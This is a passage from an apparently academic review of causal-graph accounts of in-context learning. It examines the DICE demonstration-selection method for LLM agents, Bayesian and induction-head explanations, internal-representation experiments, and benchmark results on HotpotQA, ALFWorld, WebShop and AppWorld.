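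It is less clear whether retrieving a real record counts as do(D = d). *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) argues that to connect a causal model's predictions to the world, we must determine which real actions correspond to which interventions. An action that counts as an intervention on a treatment should change the treatment in the corresponding way, without changing how the outcome depends on it. Retrieving a record changes the text in front of the language model but not the recorded events or their causes, so it is an intervention on the prompt, which needs its own node in the graph.

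Let G_t be the task and the agent's own steps so far, without any demonstrations. Let X_t be the exact prompt, f the function that the trained model computes, and u_t the randomness in how the model picks its words:

X_t := (instructions, D, G_t)

A_t := f(X_t, u_t)

In this second graph, every path from ε_D to A_t passes through the prompt, as in ε_D → D → X_t → A_t. The prompt is the middle of a chain on each path, so conditioning on its exact text blocks them all. Once the text is fixed, A_t does not depend on how the details got there. In the collider argument, by contrast, conditioning on the demonstration opened a path.

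Details can still affect the action, in a more ordinary way. If someone changes the company's name in the demonstration, the prompt changes, and the model may respond differently. How much it responds depends on f. Suppose the model copies the quirk with probability q and otherwise copies the outcome. In the coin example, the probability that it acts correctly is

P(A_t = A*) = (1 − q) · 0.75 + q · 0.5 = 0.75 − 0.25 · q

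An arrow marks only a possible influence, so the same graph fits an agent that never copies the quirk and one that always does. The harm is a quarter of q, and the arrows don't give the value of q.

### Demonstrations chosen to fit the moment

DICE uses the agent's history to choose demonstrations, so the graph should also have an arrow from the history to the retrieved demonstration. With the original variables, this arrow would create a loop, because the history H_t includes the demonstrations. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, deal with a similar loop. In their example, a careless camper will go camping in early June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, he will start a fire. If F stands for a fire and C for the camping trip, the equations are C = 1 − F and F = C, which have no solution. Separate variables for a May fire and a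 June fire remove the loop.

Separating G_t from the full prompt does the same for the agent. The history before retrieval affects which demonstration DICE selects, both go into the prompt, and the prompt determines the action:

G_t → D → X_t → A_t, with a further arrow G_t → X_t

The history is now a common cause of the demonstration and the action, so it confounds any attempt to learn from an agent's logs which demonstrations help. Demonstrations about recovering from a failed search will appear mostly in runs where a search has just failed, and those runs are harder. These demonstrations may look harmful for the same reason that surgery looked worse for kidney stones. A developer can avoid this by comparing runs with similar histories, or by picking demonstrations at random.

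The new arrow also makes the retrieved demonstration a common effect of the history and TK, so the history and TK can become dependent once the agent receives the demonstration. For example, a retrieved record that begins with a failed search is poor evidence that searches usually fail, since DICE may have selected it because it begins that way. An ideal predictor given the retrieval rule would account for this selection. A language model might not, but that would again be a property of f.

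### Can transferable knowledge be a cause?

The coin example has so far treated TK as an ordinary variable, but the definition in *DICE* makes that difficult. In the interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X is followed by a regular change in Y. *Downward Causation and Levels*, by the philosopher James Woodward, adds that X and Y must be distinct in the right way.

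Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate the problem with using variables that are not logically independent. If Martha had not said "hello", she could not have said "hello" loudly, but saying it did not cause her to say it loudly. A causal model with separate variables for saying "hello" and saying it loudly would allow a meaningless intervention in which Martha says "hello" loudly without saying "hello".

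*DICE* describes TK both as a part of D and as a cause of D, and these descriptions conflict in a similar way. If TK is a part of D, setting D to a particular text also fixes TK, but if TK is a cause of D, the intervention do(D = d) must leave TK unchanged. Dong notes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that the effect of one variable on another is undefined if the two are logically related.

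Wholes and parts can still be causally connected in some cases. Woodward holds that causes and effects are variables, whereas wholes and parts are things, and that a variable describing a whole can affect one describing a part. For instance, the voltage across a neuron's membrane affects the ion channels that are part of the membrane. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, also rejects the demand that an intervention on a higher-level variable leave the underlying details unchanged. By Woodward's standard, the lesson of a demonstration could be a cause of the model's action, though not of the demonstration's words, even though nobody can change the lesson without changing some of those words.

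The split between TK and ε_D raises another difficulty. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) considers four variables, each the number of hours a person spends on one activity in a day. They must add up to 24, so nobody can set all four to 7 or change only one. If one activity gains an hour and another loses it, it is unclear which of the two someone intervened on.

The collider argument starts from two independent causes, TK and ε_D. If TK is the useful part of a demonstration and ε_D is the remainder, they are not independent, because any detail removed from one is added to the other. For example, another company's name in the demonstration is incidental when the next question is about Ignite! Learning, but it would be useful if the next question were about that other company.

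TK also changes with the current step. After a failed search, the useful part of a record may be its example of shortening a name. Once the agent has found the company's page, the useful part may be the move from the company to its founder. The demonstration was complete before the current task began, so TK, which depends on the current step, cannot have caused it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* adds that a variable can be a cause only if it is well defined what changing its value means. A variable with the values lizard, kitten and raven may fail this test, because we have no coherent idea of turning a raven into a kitten. The problem with TK is more that "changing the transferable knowledge" could mean several things.

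Dong gives the example of a trial that sets patients' total cholesterol to a medium level. One kind of cholesterol protects against heart disease and another promotes it, so the effect depends on how much of each kind patients have. A researcher could likewise change the lesson of a demonstration by rewriting a sentence of advice or by changing the recorded actions, and an agent might respond to only one of these changes.

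Better variables can solve much of this. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, observes that many methods of causal inference lead to different conclusions depending on which variables a researcher uses, and argues that some choices are better than others. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a train that can reach a station by the left or right track. Variables for whether the train is on each track are not independent, because it can't be on both. They suggest instead using variables for whether each track is blocked, which someone could set separately.

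For the search example, let K be whether shorter names work in the search tool. K had its value before anyone recorded the demonstration, and it keeps that value from step to step. A programmer could change it by rewriting the tool, and could add or remove a quirk on one page without changing the general rule. With K defined this way, the arrows K → D and K → A* make sense, and the coin example is a fair model of them. The useful part of a demonstration at a given step is now whatever the agent can learn from D about K that matters for its next decision, and is no longer a node in the graph.

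This repair works when the two tasks share a definite fact. For a loose skill such as "search efficiently", it may be hard to find a variable that anyone could set.

### A heuristic for imperfect reasoners

The best defence of the graph is that it wasn't meant to apply to ideal predictors. Wang and colleagues say that it "intuitively explains" a limitation of in-context learning, which suggests a heuristic more than a proof. A language model isn't told how likely a page is to have a quirk, and it may not reason correctly from that probability even if it is, so each irrelevant detail in the prompt gives it another chance to make a mistake.

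On this reading, the graph shows what should and shouldn't determine the action, and it suggests an experiment. A researcher could change the company's name or the quirk, keep the lesson the same, and see whether the agent does worse. The experiment should measure performance because a change in behaviour isn't always a mistake. The ideal agent with a help page consults it after a quirk and acts at once when there was none, so it benefits from responding to the detail. If the record states its lesson outright, as in the second row of the table, responding to the quirk has no such benefit and is more likely to be an error.

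The heuristic gives weaker support to hiding the details, and DICE leaves them in the prompt anyway. If a developer removes the quirk from the record and leaves only the outcome, an agent that used to copy the quirk and now copies the outcome is right 75% of the time instead of 50%. The ideal agent with the help page drops from 0.85 points to 0.775 because it can no longer tell when to discount the demonstration. Whether a real model is more like the first agent or the second depends on the task and the model, and researchers have to run the model to find out.

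## Do language models infer a hidden task from demonstrations, or copy them?

Two agents can see the same demonstration, and one may work out a general rule while the other copies a quirk. The common-cause graph is useful only for the first agent, because only that agent recovers the common cause. The Bayesian account of in-context learning holds that a language model infers a hidden task from demonstrations and then performs it, while the rival account holds that the model continues patterns in the text. Experiments that alter a model's internal states have found signs of both.

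### A hidden task as the common cause

The Bayesian account goes back to Xie and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They argued that a model infers a latent (unobserved) concept that the examples in its prompt share. Their proof assumes that text comes from a hidden Markov model, in which a chain of unobserved states produces the words, and it says that predictions approach the best possible as the number of examples grows without limit. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, doubt that natural language fits this assumption. They replace it with a causal graph of three variables, where X is an input text, Y its label and θ the task. The graph takes one of two forms:

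X → Y ← θ

Y → X ← θ

The form X → Y ← θ suits judging whether a product review is helpful, since a review's quality leads customers to vote for it. The form Y → X ← θ suits classifying the sentiment of a film review, since people usually form an opinion before they write it down. In their experiments, Wang, Zhu and colleagues used whichever form gave higher accuracy with random demonstrations, so the direction of the arrow between X and Y was partly a practical choice.

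In the graph X → Y ← θ, the label Y is a collider because it depends on both the input X and the task θ. The input therefore provides information about the task only when the model also sees the label. For example, the text of a demonstrated review is incidental to the next review, but the model needs it to interpret the label. *DICE* treats the path through the collider as the way irrelevant details cause harm, whereas here the model learns the task through the same kind of path.

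When several examples come from one task, θ is a common cause of their labels and of the right answer for a new input, which is the role TK has in *DICE*. Wang, Zhu and colleagues assume that the demonstrations D add nothing once θ and the new input X are known. The prediction is then an average over tasks, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

P(Y | D, X) = Σ_θ P(Y | θ, X) · P(θ | D, X)

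Suppose a shop labels reviews "yes" or "no" by one of two equally likely rules. Under the first, "yes" means the review is favourable, and under the second, it means the review is useful to other customers. A tenth of the labels are mistakes under either rule. The demonstration is "Love it!", labelled "yes". This review is favourable but not useful, so the label has a probability of 0.9 under the first rule and 0.1 under the second, which makes the first rule 90% likely after the demonstration.

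The new review is "The handle came off after a week", which is useful but not favourable. The probability of "yes" is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18.

| Demonstrations | Probability of the favourable rule | Probability of "yes" for the new review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A detailed, favourable review labelled "yes" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Love it!" labelled "yes" | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Two reviews like "Love it!", both labelled "yes" | 0.99 | 0.11 |
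| "Love it!" labelled "no" | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The detailed favourable review is a correct example, but it doesn't show which rule is intended because both rules give it the same label. Good demonstrations are examples that would get different labels under the plausible tasks.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues prove that in-context prediction never makes fewer errors than a classifier that knows the true task and picks the most probable label. They add that it can match that classifier only if the model gives the true task a probability of exactly 1 for every input. The example shows that this condition is too strong. When the predictor gives the true task a probability of 0.90, it already answers "no" for the new review. More certainty would lower the probability of "yes" from 0.18 towards 0.10 without changing the answer.

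The theorem also assumes that the model's probabilities match the true distribution of the data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this is not entirely accurate, since language models underestimate the probability of rare sequences of text. A model could then identify the right task and still do it badly. Checking what a model has inferred is also hard because, as *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out, the latent variable is implicit in the computation, and researchers neither know nor control it.

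### Ranking demonstrations with learned tokens

Wang, Zhu and colleagues approximate θ with new tokens. They added ten tokens per task to the vocabulary of GPT2-large, a model with 774 million parameters. They then froze the model and trained only the new tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them, so that a text with these tokens in front led the model to the right label. (For the other direction of the graph, they trained the tokens to predict the text from the label.)

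To choose demonstrations, they took 100 labelled examples and computed the probability GPT2-large assigned to the task's tokens immediately after each one. They used the four highest-scoring examples as the demonstrations for every test question. Scoring examples one at a time also requires assuming that the demonstrations are independent and that all tasks are equally likely beforehand.

The method was tested on eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, with 124 million to 175 billion parameters, and eight text-classification datasets. Average accuracy was 57.9% with random demonstrations, 61.4% with the examples most similar to each test question and 65.0% with the four examples the method chose. On a dataset of hate speech about religion, however, similar examples did better, with 85.7% accuracy compared with 77.9% for the chosen ones.

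In a control experiment, Wang, Zhu and colleagues ranked examples with random words from the vocabulary instead of the learned tokens. GPT2-large then scored 57.2%, about the same as with randomly chosen demonstrations. The learned tokens therefore contain information about which examples help.

It is less clear that the models inferred the hidden task θ from those examples. GPT2-large averaged about 77% with the learned tokens in the prompt, compared with 65% with the four demonstrations. On a dataset with 14 topics, the scores were 93% and 57%. If the demonstrations had identified the task and the tokens represented nothing else, the two scores should have been close. The tokens may contain more information than the demonstrations, since they were trained on up to 16,384 labelled examples per dataset.

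The learned tokens may absorb unwanted patterns. In *Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables*, Bhaila, Van and colleagues (2024) conjecture that if one group receives favourable outcomes more often in the training data, the tokens will encode an association between that group and success. They add synthetic records in which group membership is independent of the outcome, and report fairer predictions as a result. A learned θ can thus mix transferable knowledge with patterns specific to one dataset. The same concern applies to *CB-Agent* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which fits a similar vector to an expert agent's choices.

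### Wrong labels and repeated patterns

One way to test whether models learn a task from examples is to make the examples wrong. Earlier work had found that correct labels hardly matter, which would mean that demonstrations only remind a model of a task it already knows. Wang, Zhu and colleagues disagree. They gave GPT2-large random demonstrations under three conditions:

| Labels in the demonstrations | Average accuracy, eight datasets | Accuracy on film reviews |
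|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57.4% | 77.1% |
| Each label replaced by a fixed random word | 47.5% | 54.1% |
| A random label for each example | 35.9% | 51.5% |

Random labels lower performance by more than 20 points, so the pairing of inputs with labels matters. But when fixed random words replaced "positive" and "negative", GPT2-large's performance on film reviews fell almost to chance, even though the pairing stayed the same. A model that learned only from the pairing would have lost nothing, so GPT2-large relied heavily on associations it had already learned for the words "positive" and "negative".

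*Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes research that separates task recognition from task learning. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from its examples, which can work without correct labels. Task learning means learning a pairing of inputs and labels that was not in the training data. In the Bayesian formula, a task is easy to recognize if it had a high probability before the examples were seen. An arbitrary pairing starts with a very low probability, and four examples may not be enough to raise it.

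A model can also succeed without representing a task. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head follows a simple rule: if token B came after token A earlier in the text, predict B the next time A appears. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports such heads in all eight small models it examines. In three models, switching off the strongest induction head reduced copying on synthetic sequences more than switching off random heads did, but it had little effect in the GPT-2 family. In one model, switching off the feed-forward block in the same layer, which processes each token separately, reduced copying even more. Induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but so do other components.

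Small models trained from scratch also learn to do more than copy. Todd et al. (2026), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained models on algebra problems whose symbols changed meaning from one problem to the next. The models developed an attention head that copies answers, but they also learned to recognise an identity element and to rule out answers by cancellation. The strategies a model learned depended on the structure of the task.

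### Looking for the task inside the model

If a model infers a task, some internal state should represent it. Two candidates are task vectors and function vectors. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) defines a task vector as the model's internal state at the last token of a prompt with examples. To compute a function vector, researchers take the attention heads that most affect the answer, average each head's output at the last token over many prompts, and add up the averages. Zhang and colleagues cite both as evidence that a vector can represent a demonstrated task and influence predictions.

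However, a single vector may not be enough. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that changing a model's state at one position did not change which task it performed, and attributes in-context learning to information spread over several positions. It also distinguishes decodability, where a researcher can read the task from an internal state, from causal relevance, where changing the state changes the behaviour.

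Much of the recent evidence comes from an artificial task designed by Park and colleagues (2025). They assigned 16 unrelated words to the squares of a 4 × 4 grid and gave a model a random walk, a list in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. The model never saw the grid. After enough words, it began to predict valid neighbours, and its internal representations of the words became arranged like the grid. The model appeared to infer a hidden structure and then use it.

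*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* gives a simpler explanation. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so a model can make a valid step by repeating whatever followed the current word last time. Switching off the induction heads, which do this kind of copying, substantially reduced accuracy, as this explanation predicts.

### A grid against a ring

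In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B text that mixed segments of walks on two hidden structures. One was the 4 × 4 grid, which has 24 links between neighbours, and the other was a ring of 16 words, which has 16 links. The model needed more text to settle on the grid than on the ring.

They read this as a preference for simpler structures, which pure copying would not produce. But a copying model could also be slower on the grid, because each of the grid's 24 links appears less often in a walk of a given length.

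The internal representations were more suggestive of inference. When half the text came from each structure, both shapes were visible in separate directions of the model's internal space, whereas copying would be expected to produce a single blend. However, the study's numerical measure suggested the opposite. It should fall as the representations of neighbouring words move closer together, but for the ring it rose from 0.785 to about 0.828 as the text grew longer.

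To test whether the model used these representations, Kowalyshyn and colleagues changed them directly. They wrote 200 pairs of prompts, each with a grid walk and a ring walk that ended on the same word. In activation patching, they saved the model's internal state at the last word of the grid walk, after a chosen layer, and inserted it at the same point while the model processed the ring walk. In steering, they computed the average difference between grid states and ring states over 1,000 walks of each kind, and added a multiple of this vector to the states in new ring walks.

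They measured how strongly the model preferred the current word's neighbours on the grid over those on the ring. On their scale, 0 means the model's preference on the ring prompt did not change, and 1 means it fully matched the model's preference on the grid prompt.

| Change made while the model processed a ring walk | Shift towards the grid |
|---|---|
| Patching after layer 16 | 0.60 |
| Patching after layer 26 | 0.86 |
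| Patching after layer 30 | 0.99 |
| Adding the difference vector | 0.09 |
| Adding five times the difference vector | 0.45 |
| Subtracting five times the difference vector | −0.19 |
| Adding five times a random vector of equal length | 0.02 |
| Adding five times a vector computed from shuffled labels | −0.01 |

The near-complete shift after layer 30 is weaker evidence of inference than it looks. By then the model has almost finished computing its next word, so patching the last position largely transplants the answer, however the model arrived at it. Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to rule out copying by looking at grid links that never appeared in the ring walk. Patching shifted the model towards those links too, from layer 26 onwards. But the transplanted state came from a 1,400-token grid walk that had almost certainly shown each of those links many times, so the model could have copied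 the answer from that walk.

Steering is better evidence for an inferred structure. The same vector went into every walk regardless of the current word, so it could not contain the answer to each one. The two control vectors did almost nothing. However, the steering vector produced less than half the full shift and had much less effect on links that the ring walk had not shown. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the overall structure work in parallel. That fits their results, although the experiments don't measure how much each contributes.

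### Representations that models build but do not use

Even a good internal map may have no effect on a model's answer. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the response, and inert otherwise. They tested four open-weight models on a problem that copying can't solve. Each model read a random walk through a grid of words, then a few pairs of words related by a rule, such as "two steps down", and had to apply the rule to a new word.

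The models reached at most about 40% accuracy on the 4 × 4 grid, even though their representations reflected the grid. When Lepori and colleagues wrote out each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models exceeded 75%. The models could therefore learn the rule, but they mostly failed to apply it to the grid in their own representations.

Matsutani and colleagues found that demonstrations help with this. They named the squares after fruits and put solved problems before the new one, each with its own walk, example pairs and answer. The fruits were in different places each time, so the models could not copy the answers. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families, even when the demonstrations used a differently shaped graph. Demonstrations also improved accuracy in choosing actions on unfamiliar websites.

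To find out why, they trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts from the model's internal states whether two fruits are neighbours. For Qwen3-4B on the 4 × 4 grid, the probe ranked a neighbouring pair above a non-neighbouring one 78% of the time without demonstrations and 76% with 16, where guessing would give 50%. The demonstrations did not improve the map, but they moved it to different directions in the model's internal space. In the last layer, the directions the probe used without demonstrations and with 16 overlapped by only 0.19, where 1 means identical.

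Matsutani and colleagues then erased the map. They removed the probe's directions from the fruits' representations in every layer, retrained the probe on what was left and repeated this 20 times. For comparison, they removed equally large parts of the representations in random directions. In Qwen3-4B on the 4 × 4 grid, the average changes in log probability correspond to these losses:

| What they erased | Fall in the right answer's probability, no demonstrations | Fall with 16 demonstrations |
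|---|---|---|
| The map | 11% | 10% |
| Random directions | 20% | 5% |

Erasing the map did more damage, relative to random erasure, when the model had demonstrations than without them. This held in all 15 combinations of three Qwen3 models and five graphs, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations increase the model's use of the map.

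The table suggests a more cautious reading, because demonstrations hardly changed the damage from erasing the map but reduced the damage from random erasure. With demonstrations, random erasure did less damage in all 15 combinations, while erasing the map did more damage in only eight. The evidence that demonstrations made models use the map more is clearest in the largest model, Qwen3-14B, where erasing the map did more damage on all five graphs. A new probe could still partly recover the map after erasure, so these numbers may understate how much the models used it.

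The models also used a shortcut, ruling out fruits that had already been mentioned. On the 4 × 4 grid, the six example pairs and the question mention 13 of the 16 fruits, and the answer is always one of the other three. Demonstrations made the models more likely to pick one of those three. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the question, which destroyed the information about the grid, the Qwen3 models did nearly as well as before. Elimination therefore explains much of the Qwen3 models' improvement, but not all of it, since they also chose correctly among the three more often than chance. Shuffling reduced the accuracy of stronger commercial models much more, and one of them, GPT-6.1-Terra, exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations and an intact walk.

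This shortcut is a problem for the common-cause graph. "Choose a fruit that the examples haven't used" holds in every demonstration and in the new problem, so it fits the definition of transferable knowledge just as well as the rule about the grid. The demonstrations can't show which rule the researcher intended. A model that learned elimination would fail if a new problem offered more candidates.

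### What an internal variable could establish

Suppose a researcher finds an internal state Z in a search agent that reveals whether shorter names work in the search tool. Let K be that fact about the tool, X_t the prompt, A_t the agent's action and A* the correct one. The graph is

K → D → X_t → Z → A_t, with a further arrow K → A*

In *DICE*, transferable knowledge (K) is a cause of the demonstration, while Z is an effect of it. A forged record of a successful search would change Z but not K. Z is therefore at best the agent's belief about the common cause.

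Reading K from Z with a probe would show only that Z contains information about K. To show that the agent uses this information, the researcher has to change Z and see whether the action changes. Even if it does, the intervention might only have copied in an answer, as patching a late layer can.

A more informative experiment would insert Z from a run about one company into a run about another. Z would carry the general rule if the agent then shortened the second company's name, or a copied action if the agent searched for the first company instead.

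The ideal predictor in the coin example uses the quirk to discount the demonstration, so a state that represents its belief must respond to the quirk. The researcher should therefore check whether Z responds to incidental details by the right amount, not whether it ignores them.

Failing to find Z would not settle the question either, since the agent might spread its belief over many positions. Finding Z would give no evidence about the arrow K → A*. For example, if the new task uses a different search tool in which shorter names fail, an agent with a perfect representation of K will confidently shorten the name and find nothing.

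## Do methods built on these graphs improve agents, and is the graph the reason?

DICE chooses an agent's demonstrations, and a newer method, ECI2D, discards unsound ones. Both start from a causal graph and raise scores. But much of the improvement comes from changes that need no graph, such as choosing new demonstrations at every step or adding program code to them. To show that the graph itself helps, researchers would have to vary a demonstration's lesson separately from its incidental details.

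### DICE on questions, chores and shopping

Wang and colleagues tested DICE on three benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and an answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly. ALFWorld is the household text game, with 134 test tasks. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a request, such as a black desk chair for under $100.

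Every agent ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, in one of three set-ups. ReAct is the basic agent loop. In Reflexion, the agent gets five tries at a task and criticises its failures. In LATS, the agent searches a tree of possible actions. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right, without and with DICE.

| Set-up | HotpotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 32.1 → 41.4 | 57.5 → 67.9 | 28.0 → 35.0 |
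| Reflexion | 51.6 → 58.9 | 74.6 → 82.1 | 35.0 → 38.2 |
| LATS | 63.3 → 71.4 | – | 38.0 → 39.5 |

Every score rose, by 1.5 to 10.4 points. On ALFWorld, the ReAct agent improved most on tasks with two objects, where its successes rose from 4 to 8 out of 17. It did not improve on tasks that involve cooling something.

On ALFWorld, DICE has much less room to improve agents that use newer models. In *MemPlan* (2026), a study of planning in text games, a ReAct agent with GPT-5.1 completed 132 of 134 ALFWorld tasks (98.5%). Researchers would need harder tasks to test whether DICE helps such an agent.

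### Splitting the gain

Wang and colleagues also compared DICE with two older ways of choosing demonstrations. KATE picks those most similar to the new task, and EPR trains an extra model to pick them. Both choose once, at the start of the task. A version of DICE that also chooses only once makes it possible to divide the ReAct agent's gain into parts.

| How the agent gets its demonstrations | HotpotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
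|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct's usual demonstrations | 32.1 | 57.5 | 28.0 |
| KATE, once per task | 34.7 | 58.2 | 30.5 |
| EPR, once per task | 36.5 | 60.3 | 30.1 |
| DICE, once per task | 36.3 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| DICE, at every step | 41.4 | 67.9 | 35.0 |

Replacing the usual demonstrations with similar ones adds 2.6, 0.7 and 2.5 points on the three benchmarks. Choosing them by comparing transferable knowledge instead, still once per task, adds another 1.6, 3.0 and 0.8 points. Choosing again at every step adds a further 5.1, 6.7 and 3.7 points, more than half of the total gain on each benchmark.

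The causal graph is the reason for comparing transferable knowledge, and the gain from that comparison is small, about eight questions out of 500 on HotpotQA and four tasks on each of the other two benchmarks. These differences could easily be chance, since the standard error of a single score is about 2 points with 500 tasks and 4 points with 134. EPR, which is not based on a causal graph, scored slightly higher than once-per-task DICE on HotpotQA.

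The larger part of the gain, which comes from choosing demonstrations at every step, might have nothing to do with transferable knowledge. Wang and colleagues ran KATE and EPR only once per task, so we don't know how well choosing by similarity alone would work if it were also repeated at every step. If KATE then scored 41 on HotpotQA, the graph would have contributed almost nothing to the final result, but if KATE stayed at 35, comparing transferable knowledge would be essential to the gain.

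Even DICE's small lead over KATE may arise simply because DICE compares summaries written by a language model, while KATE uses no summaries. Perhaps any decent summary of a long record is easier to match than the original text. Wang and colleagues could check this by asking the same model for an ordinary summary, without mentioning transferable knowledge.

The DICE paper offers further evidence for its score by grouping HotpotQA runs by the average score of the demonstrations DICE picked. Runs whose demonstrations scored higher had more correct answers. But question difficulty could confound this comparison, because a common type of question will have close matches in the demonstration pool and may also be easier to answer.

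When Wang and colleagues limited the pool to demonstrations that scored below 0.5, DICE's lead over ordinary selection grew. This is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because if the score measures transferable knowledge, this pool had less of it and the lead should have shrunk. They take the result as a sign that the method can extract transferable knowledge from poor examples.

### Similar gains without a graph

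*TRAD* (2024) chose demonstrations at every step before DICE did. The agent writes a thought about its current situation, and the system searches expert records for steps with similar thoughts. The thought is an abstraction of the situation, much like the summary TK_t in DICE, but *TRAD* uses no causal graph.

In some experiments, a demonstration chosen at random gives an agent most of the benefit of a relevant one. When Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-4o the record of a similar AppWorld task, it scored 29 points higher than with no examples. With the record of a random task, it scored 24 points higher. When the agent already had two well-chosen full records, adding excerpts chosen at every step by plain similarity left its score unchanged at 65.8%.

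*SkillAny* (2026) comes closer to the control that DICE lacks, because it keeps the timing fixed and changes only how the system chooses skills, which are procedures learned from earlier tasks. A GPT-4.1 agent received skills at every step while working on simulated websites. When the system matched skills to the task alone, the agent scored 30.3 on a shopping site, 32.6 on a forum and 30.8 on a map site. When the system gave the current page equal weight, the scores were 34.6, 35.9 and 32.3. Matching skills to the current situation therefore seems to help beyond the benefit of refreshing the prompt, but these are single runs and the smallest difference is 1.5 points.

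The largest gains come from *Inference-Time Distillation*, in which Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried to get a cheap model to do the work of an expensive one. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt 500 ALFWorld training tasks and stored its plans, reasoning and actions. GPT-4.1-mini then worked on 134 new tasks. At every step it received excerpts from the six stored records that best matched its goal, plan and reasoning, by average cosine similarity. Its success rate rose from 18% with no examples to 87%, close to Claude's 89%. With a single excerpt it reached 75%. On AppWorld, its success rate rose from 28% to 55%.

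The jump from 18% to 87% is not comparable with DICE's 10.4 points, because Wang and colleagues started from an agent that already had demonstrations. A fairer comparison is between choosing once and choosing at every step, which Sarukkai and colleagues also tested:

| When the system chooses | Benchmark | Success rate | Cost, as a share of Claude's |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | ALFWorld | 87% | 43% |
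| Once per task | ALFWorld | 87% | 54% |
| At every step | AppWorld | 55% | 15% |
| Once per task | AppWorld | 54% | 24% |

In Sarukkai and colleagues' experiment, choosing examples at every step instead of once made the agent cheaper to run but hardly more accurate, whereas in DICE the same change raised the score on ALFWorld by 6.7 points. One possible reason is that Sarukkai and colleagues also changed how much of each record the agent saw. It saw whole records when they chose examples once, but only excerpts of three to five steps when they chose at every step. Losing the rest of the record may have roughly cancelled the benefit of better timing.

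The models and retrievers differ too. GPT-4.1-mini is newer than gpt-3.5-turbo, and the stored records include a stronger model's plans and reasoning. Sarukkai and colleagues compared texts with MiniLM, a small embedding model, instead of asking a language model for summaries. On ALFWorld their agent was nearly as good as Claude, which left it little room to improve. That can't be the whole explanation, because on AppWorld the agent was far behind Claude and choosing at every step still made almost no difference.

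These results don't refute DICE, but they make it risky to assume that choosing at every step improves accuracy in general. They also show that an agent can get far with plain similarity and good records. The records don't have to come from a stronger model. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, agents improved from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld just by accumulating their own successful records.

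### What failed agents had not seen

Sarukkai and colleagues looked for the cause of 53 failures by the cheaper model on AppWorld tasks that Claude had completed. They gave the records to another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, which found the step where Claude acted differently in an important way, then judged whether the retrieved examples explained the cheaper model's mistake.

In one of these tasks, the agent had to remove songs from a Spotify queue. Claude deleted them from back to front so that the positions of the remaining songs didn't change. GPT-4.1-mini had three retrieved examples, one of which showed how to read the queue, but none showed how to delete songs from it, and GPT-4.1-mini failed the task.

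Gemini linked 48 of the 53 failures to the examples. In 33 of those, the examples lacked something the agent needed, such as a particular operation or a way to handle an error. Gemini attributed four others to contradictory examples, and only one to the agent not applying the right behaviour after seeing it. We would expect this pattern from an agent that can repeat what its examples contain but has trouble doing what they don't show.

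The evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Sarukkai and colleagues asked Gemini what the examples "fail to teach", which encourages it to find a gap. They also don't report how often such gaps occurred in tasks that the agent completed. If most successful runs had gaps as well, gaps would explain little about why the agent failed. As future work, they suggest adding an example of the missing operation and running the agent again, which would test the explanation.

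If the pattern holds, it matters for the argument behind DICE, because Wang and colleagues worry about misleading details that a demonstration adds to the prompt. In these failures, the more common problem was that the demonstrations lacked a lesson that would have helped. A method that finds more relevant records could fix that problem even if incidental details did no harm.

### Right answers and lucky reasoning

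A demonstration can teach the wrong lesson even if it ends in success. Suppose a model has to count the pens in 2 boxes of 2, and it writes "2 + 2 = 4". The answer is right, but adding the two numbers would give the wrong total for 3 boxes of 5.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, try to remove such examples. They work with models that answer single questions, not with agents. These models write their own demonstrations, each made up of a rationale (a written chain of reasoning) followed by an answer. The usual practice is to keep every demonstration with a correct answer.

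Let X be the question, R the rationale and Y the answer. Keeping all the correct ones assumes that the rationale led to the answer:

X → R → Y

But the model may have remembered the answer or guessed it from a surface pattern, and then written a rationale to fit:

X → Y, with further arrows X → R and Y → R

Data can sometimes distinguish these two graphs, although Ye and colleagues argue that they are observationally equivalent, meaning that they produce exactly the same data. By Verma and Pearl's theorem, equivalent graphs must link the same pairs of variables, and only the graph with the invented rationale links X directly to Y. In the chain X → R → Y, the question and the answer are independent once the rationale is known, so enough data could rule out the chain by showing that they are still dependent. The other graph can't be ruled out this way because it links every pair of variables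 and so fits any distribution.

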